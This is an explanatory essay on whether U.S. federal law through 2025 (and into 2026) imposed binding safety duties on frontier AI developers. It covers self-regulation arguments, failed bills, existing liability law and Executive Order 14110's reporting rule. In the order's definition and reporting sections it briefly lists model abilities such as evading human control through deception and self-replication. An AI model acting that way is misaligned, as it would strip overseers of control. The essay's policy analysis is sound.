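# Did the forecast of no binding AI safety law hold in the United States? Federal inaction, 2016 to 2025

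## The forecast that self-regulation would make AI safety law unnecessary, and how to test it

By the end of 2025, the U.S. Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier AI models to assess, reduce or disclose severe risks. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and legislators usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Federal agencies did regulate many products containing AI, such as drones and medical devices.

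In 2016 and 2017, several industry groups, think tanks and officials advised against broad new laws on AI. They thought companies could govern themselves and agencies could extend existing rules to cover the rest. Self-regulation here means rules that companies write, adopt and police themselves, alone or through an industry body. Read as a forecast, the advice looks at least partly right. How right depends on whether the United States went without such laws and, separately, on whether it did so because self-regulation worked.

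### What people wrote in 2016 and 2017

In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public for comments on AI and received 161 responses. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, summarized them that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". Commenters thought that existing regulation had the right goals and structure and that agencies could adapt it, for instance by updating car safety rules to cover driverless cars.

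The phrase therefore comes from the commenters, and it is advice for that time only. The Council's own advice was milder: start from the existing rules, ask whether they cover the risk, adapt them if they do not, and look for ways to keep compliance costs low. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, complained that many of the same comments called for precautionary intervention, above all against discrimination by algorithms. The two descriptions could both be true, since a person can want rules against biased software and still oppose a general AI law, but "consensus" still seems too strong a word.

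The Council did make a prediction about technology. It expected general AI, which would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be at least decades away, and it concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its case studies in regulation were driverless cars and drones. Because it was writing mostly about machines other than frontier AI models, reading its work as a forecast about those models is a stretch.

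In early September 2016, a New York Times article, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, described meetings among researchers from Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. According to the article, one main concern in the industry was that regulators might write rules for its AI work, so the companies were devising "a framework for a self-policing organization". The account of the group's aims came from four people who were not authorized to speak publicly, and it was not yet clear how the policing would work.

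The article also covered the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project to assess the effects of AI every five years. Its panel of experts considered attempts to regulate "A.I. in general" misguided, because AI is not a single thing and its risks differ by domain. The newspaper paraphrased this as an argument that regulating AI would be impossible, which is a much stronger claim than the passage it quoted. Peter Stone, a University of Texas computer scientist and panel member, told the paper, "We're not saying that there should be no regulation." He added that there was a right way and a wrong way to do it. The panel's policy chapter, AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)*, supports his statement. In it, the panel called for more technical expertise at every level of government and considered it inadvisable to leave software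 components unregulated in safety-critical uses.

The companies announced their organization on September 28, 2016, as the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Each of the five had a representative on its ten-member board, Fortune (2016) reported, and the announcement included a statement that the group did not intend to lobby government. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory and a founding participant, presented the partnership as a way to break down barriers between research teams at rival companies. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Apple among the founding companies and records that six non-profit board members joined in 2017. It gives the group's purposes as formulating best practices, improving public understanding and providing a platform for discussion. None of these purposes clearly includes policing, which had been the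 point of the plan in early September.

Think tanks supplied arguments for self-regulation. In *2017 Policy Priorities*, written for the Niskanen Center, Ryan Hagemann (2016) urged the incoming Congress and administration to practice "regulatory forbearance" and intervene only once the prospect of harm became realistic enough to merit it. He wanted government to promote industry self-regulation "as a first step" toward standards, ideally through independent validators or consortiums such as the Partnership on AI. He predicted that AI would probably pose no fundamental threat to human existence for many decades, but he did not predict what Congress would do. He wrote partly because he feared that bad regulation could stymie the technology.

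The same fear appears in a June 2016 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The report tried to debunk five "myths", including that AI would destroy most jobs and that it would eventually exterminate humanity. ITIF thought these stories had spread so widely that there was a real risk policymakers would try to slow AI down. If anything, the report suggests that ITIF expected a law, since it would have had little reason to give this warning if it were confident that none was coming.

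Thierer and colleagues made the fullest case. They defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. They argued that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Their main evidence was the history of the internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration let the private sector lead, while the European Union imposed restrictive data protection rules. By 2015 eleven of the twenty leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU. Thierer and colleagues inferred that similarly light regulation would work for AI.

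The comparison supports a claim about growth better than one about safety. It also assumes that the harms of AI resemble those of websites, which appear early and can be repaired afterwards. Thierer and colleagues acknowledged this gap in a footnote, allowing that regulation may deserve more consideration where a threat is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. That standard is hard to meet when the probability of the danger is disputed.

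They also did not rule out law. Their ten-point checklist for policymakers lists reliance on existing law and the courts fifth, industry self-regulation seventh, and "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems" ninth. The nearest thing to a forecast in any of these texts is their remark that soft law was "perhaps the likeliest way forward for much AI oversight", which is tentative and does not cover all oversight. Soft law means standards, codes and pledges that set expectations which government cannot directly enforce.

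In October 2017 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) released a set of AI principles. ITI is a trade group, separate from the similarly named think tank, and its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, ITI asked governments to tailor any laws to particular applications, which implies that there might be some. It also urged them to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede responsible AI. Gizmodo Australia reported that it also asked them to protect source code and proprietary algorithms. In return, the industry promised to design AI responsibly. Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017) carried a statement by ITI's president, Dean Garfield, that the principles would "formalize" this promise.

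Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* gives the plainest account of the bargain. It reported that the companies hoped showing they could police themselves would "help stave off government regulation", though this was the journalist's wording, not ITI's. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, objected that self-regulation has "no teeth" if a company breaks rank and may be less transparent than oversight by a public regulator. Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group’s AI Principles* (2017) reprinted his objection.

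The best-known advocate of AI regulation was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Fortune, 2017) and a rare case where regulation had to be proactive. Three weeks later he had softened this to a proposal that governments study the technology (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). By November he was arguing on Twitter that AI should be regulated like food, drugs, aircraft and cars, and pointing out that abolishing the Federal Aviation Administration would not make flying safer.

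Musk also told the governors that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street (transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*). If he was right, law tends to come after visible harm, whether or not acting sooner would be better. Someone in 2017 could therefore have accepted his opinion of the danger and still have bet that no statute would pass for years.

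### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast that people now credit or mock is thus a reconstruction. It contains three separate claims:

- **The outcome claim:** legislators will pass no binding AI safety law.
- **The sufficiency claim:** self-regulation will control the risks well enough without such a law.
- **The causal claim:** legislators will pass no such law because self-regulation is sufficient.

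None of these writers makes all three claims. Thierer and colleagues come close to the outcome claim. Hagemann relies on a provisional version of the sufficiency claim, that self-regulation is enough as a "first step", and ITI's principles make sense only if something like it is true. The causal claim appears as a hope that Axios attributed to the companies. None of them set a date. "At this time" could have meant two years or ten, so the end of 2025 is a cutoff chosen afterwards. It is fairly favorable to critics of self-regulation because it allows a long time for a law to pass.

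The causal claim requires the other two claims to be true, but their truth isn't enough to establish it. Either of those two could also be true without the other, since Congress might pass nothing while self-regulation fails, or legislate even though companies were managing the risks well. A weaker version of the causal claim is closer to what Axios described. Legislators respond to what they can see of an industry, so companies that convincingly appear responsible could hold off a law even if their practices were poor. Self-regulation would then explain the absence of a law without having controlled the risk.

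### The same outcome for a different reason

A legal scholar who had little faith in self-regulation made a much more definite prediction. Gary Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, considered it "safe to say" that there would be no comprehensive traditional regulation of AI for some time. Marchant, who directs a center on law and technology at Arizona State University, got there without supposing that companies would behave well. His reasons concern the machinery of government:

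- AI cuts across industries and across the jurisdictions of agencies, so a coordinated response is hard to organize.
- Many of its risks, from technological unemployment to a future superintelligence, fall within no existing agency's remit.
- The technology develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem.
- Its risks and benefits are too uncertain for confident rules in advance, and governments are reluctant to hinder an industry in which they compete with other countries.

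Marchant expected soft law to fill the gap, but he called it a "second-best" approach and its unenforceability an Achilles' heel. The "good guys" comply with it while the "bad guys" do not, companies can use it to appear to address a problem without doing so, and its wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. Much of his paper discusses ways to add some outside enforcement. For example, insurers could require risk management as a condition of cover, and courts could treat a well-known private standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

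Both Marchant and the advocates of self-regulation would have expected the United States to have no binding federal AI safety statute at the end of 2025, so its absence doesn't show whose account is right. Marchant's account has an advantage because he said that a disaster would break the pattern, and he expected a drastic and badly fitted law to follow. His forecast is also harder to refute, because he ruled out only *comprehensive* regulation and allowed for piecemeal law on particular applications and risks. A narrow statute on frontier AI models would therefore refute the outcome claim but perhaps not Marchant's forecast.

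### What counts as a binding AI safety law

Three kinds of federal instrument come up often in this debate, and they differ in who makes them and how long they last. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It can place new duties on private companies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it, a court strikes it down, or it expires on a date set in its text.

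An agency rule is issued by a body such as the Federal Aviation Administration, under power granted by an earlier statute. Agencies usually publish a draft and take comments first. The finished rule binds private parties as firmly as a statute does, but the agency cannot exceed the power it was given. For example, the drone rule of August 2016 allowed non-recreational flights of aircraft under 55 pounds, by day, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. For driverless cars, the federal road safety agency acknowledged, in a passage that Hagemann quoted, that it would need "fundamental statutory changes" to replace manufacturers' own certification with agency approval before sale.

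An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can tell agencies to use powers they already have, which may affect companies, but it cannot create new powers over those companies. The next president can revoke it by signing another order.

State laws also bind companies that do business in the state, unless federal law displaces (preempts) them. Hagemann favored regulatory restraint, but he wanted Congress to preempt troublesome state and local legislation on driverless cars. Someone who opposes regulation may therefore still ask for a federal law. The forecast can also fail in a state even if it holds at the federal level.

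For this test, a law is binding if it creates a legal duty that someone can enforce by a penalty or a court order. It is an AI safety law if the duty falls on developers of AI models and requires them to assess, reduce or disclose severe risks. A law that only requires disclosure would count if it penalizes developers who fail to disclose. The drone rule is binding and concerns safety, but it would not count because it governs the flying of aircraft. In 2018 California's legislature adopted a resolution "expressing support" for a set of AI principles that researchers had drawn up at the Asilomar conference center. The resolution would not count either, because it creates no enforceable duty.

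General law is the hardest case to classify. Marchant pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly adopts a code of conduct and then ignores it. This threat is real, but it enforces a duty to avoid deceiving people. A company that made no promises would have no safety obligations on this ground, so the Commission's power is not an AI safety law.

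The result depends heavily on which laws count as binding AI safety law. The outcome claim would fail almost at once if any law that mentions AI counted, but it could hardly fail if the only law that counted were a licensing regime for all of AI.

### How little a missing statute proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that self-regulation works, and then learns that Congress has passed no AI safety statute. How much should that change her estimate?

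The answer turns on how much likelier the news is if self-regulation works than if it does not. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let the probability of "no statute" be 0.95 if self-regulation works. If it does not work the probability is lower, but perhaps not by much. Marchant's obstacles operate however companies behave, and a bill can die in Congress for reasons that have nothing to do with its subject. Say 0.85. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

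P(works | no statute) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.900 ≈ 0.53

She moves from 50% to about 53%. The outcome claim has come true in full, and the sufficiency claim has gained three points.

A defender of self-regulation can dispute the 0.85 probability that Congress passes no statute if self-regulation fails. If Congress were quick to legislate whenever an industry failed to control itself, so that the figure was 0.50, the absence of a statute would raise the probability that self-regulation works to about 66%. The dispute is therefore more about how readily Congress responds to failure than about AI companies. With the original numbers, the passage of a statute would have shifted the probability more than its absence did, cutting it to 25%. This is because a statute has a probability of 0.05 if self-regulation works and 0.15 if it does not.

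She needs evidence that would look very different if the claim were true than if it were false. For the sufficiency claim, the obvious evidence is whether companies kept their promises. Suppose, again for illustration, that outside auditors have a 0.7 chance of finding the promises largely kept if self-regulation works, and a 0.2 chance if it does not. A good audit would then take her from 50% to 78%, and a bad one down to about 27%. Real audits are harder to interpret, since a company can fully keep a weak promise. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems, for much the same reason as the absence of a statute, because a catastrophe may be unlikely in any given decade even under poor safeguards.

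Testing the causal claim requires evidence about why lawmakers declined to regulate. If they did so because companies had the risks under control, some should have said so when they voted down or vetoed a bill, and their support for a law should have risen when companies were caught breaking their commitments. Lawmakers don't always give their real reasons, but if hardly any of them said self-regulation was adequate, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

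Comparing jurisdictions may be a better test than either. The leading developers offer much the same models in many places, under much the same internal rules. If those rules made legislation pointless, legislators elsewhere should mostly have reached that conclusion too. Where they passed binding laws instead, the difference must come from something other than the companies' conduct. A defender of the causal claim could reply that Europeans tolerate less risk, which is roughly how Thierer and colleagues explained the internet's history. That reply would be harder to make about an American state, especially California, where many of the companies have their headquarters.

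## What Congress passed and did not pass, 2016 to 2025

Between 2016 and 2025, Congress enacted a fair number of laws that mention AI. The usual source for counts is the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Four passed both chambers in 2024. State legislatures passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives 150 for 2025.

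The Index also counts regulations from federal agencies and the White House. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found one in 2016 and 25 in 2023, and later editions found 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. A dash in the table means that these editions give no exact number for that year.

| Year | Federal bills proposed | Federal laws passed | State laws passed | Federal regulations |
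|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 171 | – | 49 | 25 |
| 2024 | 221 | 4 | 131 | 59 |
| 2025 | – | – | 150 | 58 |

Congress enacted four of 221 AI proposals, or under 2%. But it enacts only a few percent of bills on any subject, so the low rate is weak evidence that it was especially reluctant to legislate on AI. Members also took an interest in AI. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on the subject in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

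### How the Index counts

A law enters the Index if "artificial intelligence" appears in its title or text, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). This rule can undercount AI legislation, because a defense authorization act with many separate AI provisions counts as one law. It can also include laws that have little to do with AI. One of Stanford HAI's examples from 2024 is a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, of which $25 million is for AI in state government.

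The federal total depends on the counting method. The Index's 2025 edition lists 27 AI-related laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition, which used a different database, Digital Policy Alert, lists 25 from 2016 to 2025. The total fell by two even though the later edition covers an extra year, in which Congress passed at least one AI law. The state series looks steadier. California's total rose from 42 to 62 between the two editions, which matches the 20 laws that Stanford HAI recorded there in 2025. However, a report by VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University) found only 142 state AI laws from 2019 to 2024, while the Index lists 180 for 2023 and 2024 alone, presumably because the two define an AI law differently.

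A bigger problem is that a keyword count doesn't show whom a law binds or whether it tightens or loosens regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's main AI laws, mostly restricts what government may do to people who own and use computing resources. The count of federal regulations has the same problem. Stanford HAI searches the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which includes executive orders. One of the 2025 entries is President Trump's order on "removing barriers" to American AI leadership, which directed agencies to suspend or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with it.

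The state numbers also don't show how the content of the laws changed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* reports that in 2025 state lawmakers moved away from compliance duties, such as impact assessments, and toward transparency. Their most common safeguard was requiring that people be told they were dealing with an AI system. The duties could therefore have become lighter on average even as the count rose from 131 laws to 150.

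### The federal laws that passed

The most ambitious federal AI statute of the period is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress included it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and it became law when the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021. The AI statute created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, an advisory committee and a program of research institutes. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a risk management framework for AI.

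That framework is the closest the act comes to AI safety, and the statute makes it voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. NIST published it in January 2023 and extended it to generative AI in 2024. Its recommended steps include deciding how much risk to tolerate and involving people other than the developers in regular assessments. The act binds federal agencies but offers developers the kind of soft law that Marchant expected.

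Several smaller statutes also cover how the government itself uses and buys AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directed the White House budget office to guide agencies in their use of AI, and the AI Training Act of 2022 required training for federal officials who buy it. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023, required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. None of these is a safety law for frontier AI models, because none places a duty on developers for training or releasing a model.

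Defense authorization acts carry so much AI law because Congress passes one every year and can attach provisions that might never get a vote alone. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, comes closest to addressing frontier models. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's guardrails as "very limited". It requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate how their AI models perform on safety, efficacy and fairness, and to apply similar testing standards to publicly available models they use, such as ChatGPT.

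This may put some pressure on developers, because a company that wants the contract will have to satisfy the tests. But the legal duty falls on the intelligence agencies as customers. A developer that doesn't sell to them has no obligation, and one that does can stop selling. The same act also bars agencies from compelling vendors to alter models to favor particular viewpoints.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is different because it binds private parties. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a notice. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills up to August 3, 2026, shows it as the only one enacted. Stanford HAI writes that the act also allows victims to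 sue for damages. This looks like a mistake, since Steptoe lists that right under a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which had passed only the Senate.

The forecast was wrong from that date if it meant "no binding federal law about AI." The TAKE IT DOWN Act has penalties and deals with a serious harm that AI has made much easier to inflict. But it fails the test for an AI safety law, because its duties fall on the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. The act does not require the developer of the model that produced the image to test or change the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought the social network X in March 2025, so it has duties under the act as a platform owner but none as the developer of the Grok models.

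### The proposals that failed

Congress had proposals for a frontier safety law from 2023 on. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a US AI act. It called for an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The body could have audited license holders, and people harmed by AI could have sued.

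This framework would easily have met the definition of a binding AI safety law, but the senators never turned the whole of it into a bill, so no committee could vote on it. Hawley and Blumenthal got slightly further with a short, related bill to deny AI companies the immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites for what their users post. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

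Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a separate effort that same September, a series of nine closed "Insight Forums" at which senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. At the first, whose guests included Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. By his account, everyone raised a hand. Agreeing that government has some role commits a company to very little, but an industry publicly insisting that self-regulation was enough would probably not have agreed even to that.

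In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published an AI policy roadmap for Senate committees. They called for spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require frontier models to be evaluated before release, but did not draft a requirement themselves. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would have required developers and users of certain AI systems to assess or certify them. The bill defined those systems mainly by sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice. The full Senate never voted on it.

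House leaders set up a bipartisan task force in February 2024, with 24 members led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California. The task force published a report that December with more than 250 pages and 89 recommendations. It favored an incremental approach in which existing regulators handle AI within their own sectors, and it did not propose a general duty on frontier developers to test their models or disclose risks.

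Sixteen months later, Obernolte and Lieu combined more than 20 earlier proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* summarizes it, the bill would have a federal center define safety metrics and standardize red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It would also protect whistleblowers. Most of its duties again fall on agencies.

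Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025, this time with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have created a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Developers would have had to take part and, on request, hand over information including the model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). They could not have deployed a covered model until they complied, and violations would have cost at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there at the end of the year.

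The two efforts backed by party leaders, Schumer's forums and the House task force, proposed no duties on frontier developers. The two proposals with strong duties came from the same pair of senators, and neither got a committee vote. Congress's inaction is hard to interpret because it never held a floor vote on such duties, and there is hardly any record of members saying that companies had made the duties unnecessary.

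### Does existing law already bind developers?

A defender of the 2016 advice could object that Congress's record on new laws is the wrong evidence. The commenters thought existing rules would cover AI, and American law has no general exemption for software that learns. If a developer already faces product liability, consumer protection law and sector regulators, the phrase "no binding law" is misleading.

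The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* summarizes federal laws that already relate to AI. Agencies have applied older statutes to the technology. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers algorithmic scores used in hiring, so they need, for example, a worker's consent to obtain one. The Federal Election Commission took the view that the ban on fraudulently impersonating a campaign is "technology neutral" and so applies to AI-generated fakes.

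The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair practices, which include conduct likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, even if nobody lied. In December 2023 it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the chain from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to report how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Several frontier developers therefore had a legal duty to disclose some safety information under a statute that long predated their products.

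But the Rite Aid case was against a company that used AI, and it came after the harm. The chatbot orders were a one-time inquiry into a single kind of harm. Neither created a standing duty to assess new models for risks such as their usefulness in building a biological weapon. Sector regulators have a similar limit. The Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence about an AI system sold as a medical device, but no sector regulator covers a general-purpose model until someone puts it to a particular use, and the most severe risks may not depend on any approved use.

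Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, gives the objection its best support. A company that injures people by failing to take reasonable care can owe them damages, so it has a legal duty to reduce risk that courts will enforce. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Fear of such lawsuits probably explains some of the testing developers do.

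This matters less than it seems for the outcome claim, because judges and state legislatures, not Congress, made most American tort law. Tort law also works poorly for the risks at issue here, because a plaintiff must first suffer an injury and then prove what caused it. If a model contributed to a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of liability would deter too little. And nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Courts might look to the industry's own standards, as Marchant suggested, in which case self-regulation would determine the legal duty. Uncertainty about the law gave Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley more reason to introduce the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them.

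Two agency actions came closer to a frontier safety rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order used an older statute to require reports from frontier developers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict foreign transfers of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private). A generous reader could call this a duty to reduce the severe risk of a hostile state obtaining a dangerous model. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

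AI developers can face serious legal consequences once a product injures someone, so the objection is right that they do not operate outside the law. But at the end of 2025, no federal law required a developer to find out whether a frontier model was dangerous before releasing it, or to tell anyone if it was.

### The score for Congress

On that narrower definition, the outcome claim held for Congress through December 31, 2025. No bill placing such a duty on frontier developers had reached a floor vote in either chamber. In a review that December, Lau and colleagues wrote that Congress had made "little progress" on AI regulation even as the White House moved against state laws.

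The claim still held in early December 2026, though pressure for a law had grown much stronger. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and the president opposed regulation. Later that month the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, and on December 4 advocacy groups, experts and some industry leaders were still urging Congress to act. A rule on chatbots has advanced further. In June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package that, according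 to Steptoe's summary, requires chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to a machine.

The pending bills on frontier AI models are much tougher than anything before 2025. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was in committee in late November.

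Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Trump vetoed a frontier safety bill and every member voted, a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

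## The 2023 executive order's reporting rule and its revocation in 2025

The federal government came closest to imposing a binding safety duty on frontier developers in Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI companies. It is the main exception in an order that mostly instructs agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

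### How the order used the Defense Production Act

Biden needed an existing statute to bind companies by executive order. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. It authorizes the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024). The power is broad because the act counts homeland security as part of national defense. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

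The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting those abilities.

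Nobody can apply that definition with confidence before testing a model, so the order added a provisional compute threshold. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters are slower, but the government could still learn from the reports who was able to train a covered model.

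Developers had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** what they were doing or planning, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and what measures protected them from theft.
- **Safety tests:** how the model performed in red-teaming based on guidance that NIST was to write, and what the company had done to reduce the risks. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

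The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose these requirements. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey meets the test for a binding AI safety law because the government could punish a developer that refused to answer.

Section 4.2 only required developers to report information. It did not require them to reach any level of safety, fix a danger they found, or wait for permission before releasing a model. It probably could not have, because the provision of the act that BIS relied on is a power to gather information. The interim wording covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for a danger had no results to report. The public would not have learned much, because the act forbids publishing confidential information collected this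 way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which one survey could not provide. BIS released a proposed rule for regular reporting on September 9, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Each quarter, a company would have notified BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. BIS would have replied with questions about training, test results and the security of model weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with no more such activities would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

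BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It thought the threshold for models was higher than the computation used for all or virtually all models then in use, so the proposal mostly concerned the next generation. BIS estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

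BIS had to justify its safety questions as questions about defense supply. It argued that the military would need to build these models into its equipment and that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents, so the government needed to know how developers had tested them. The argument is coherent but an indirect basis for a safety rule. The Mercatus Center pointed out that an order driven by concerns about broad "societal harms", including discrimination and job losses, based its testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War defense law. Section 4.2 fits that law better than the order as a whole does, because it covers weapons, cyberattacks and theft rather than discrimination or jobs.

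*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, also objected to using a computing-power threshold to decide who must report. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. The much lower threshold for biological models partly reflects this weakness. But before training starts, developers can estimate how much computing power they will use, while they can't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

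The comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November, and Commerce did not finish it before Biden left office.

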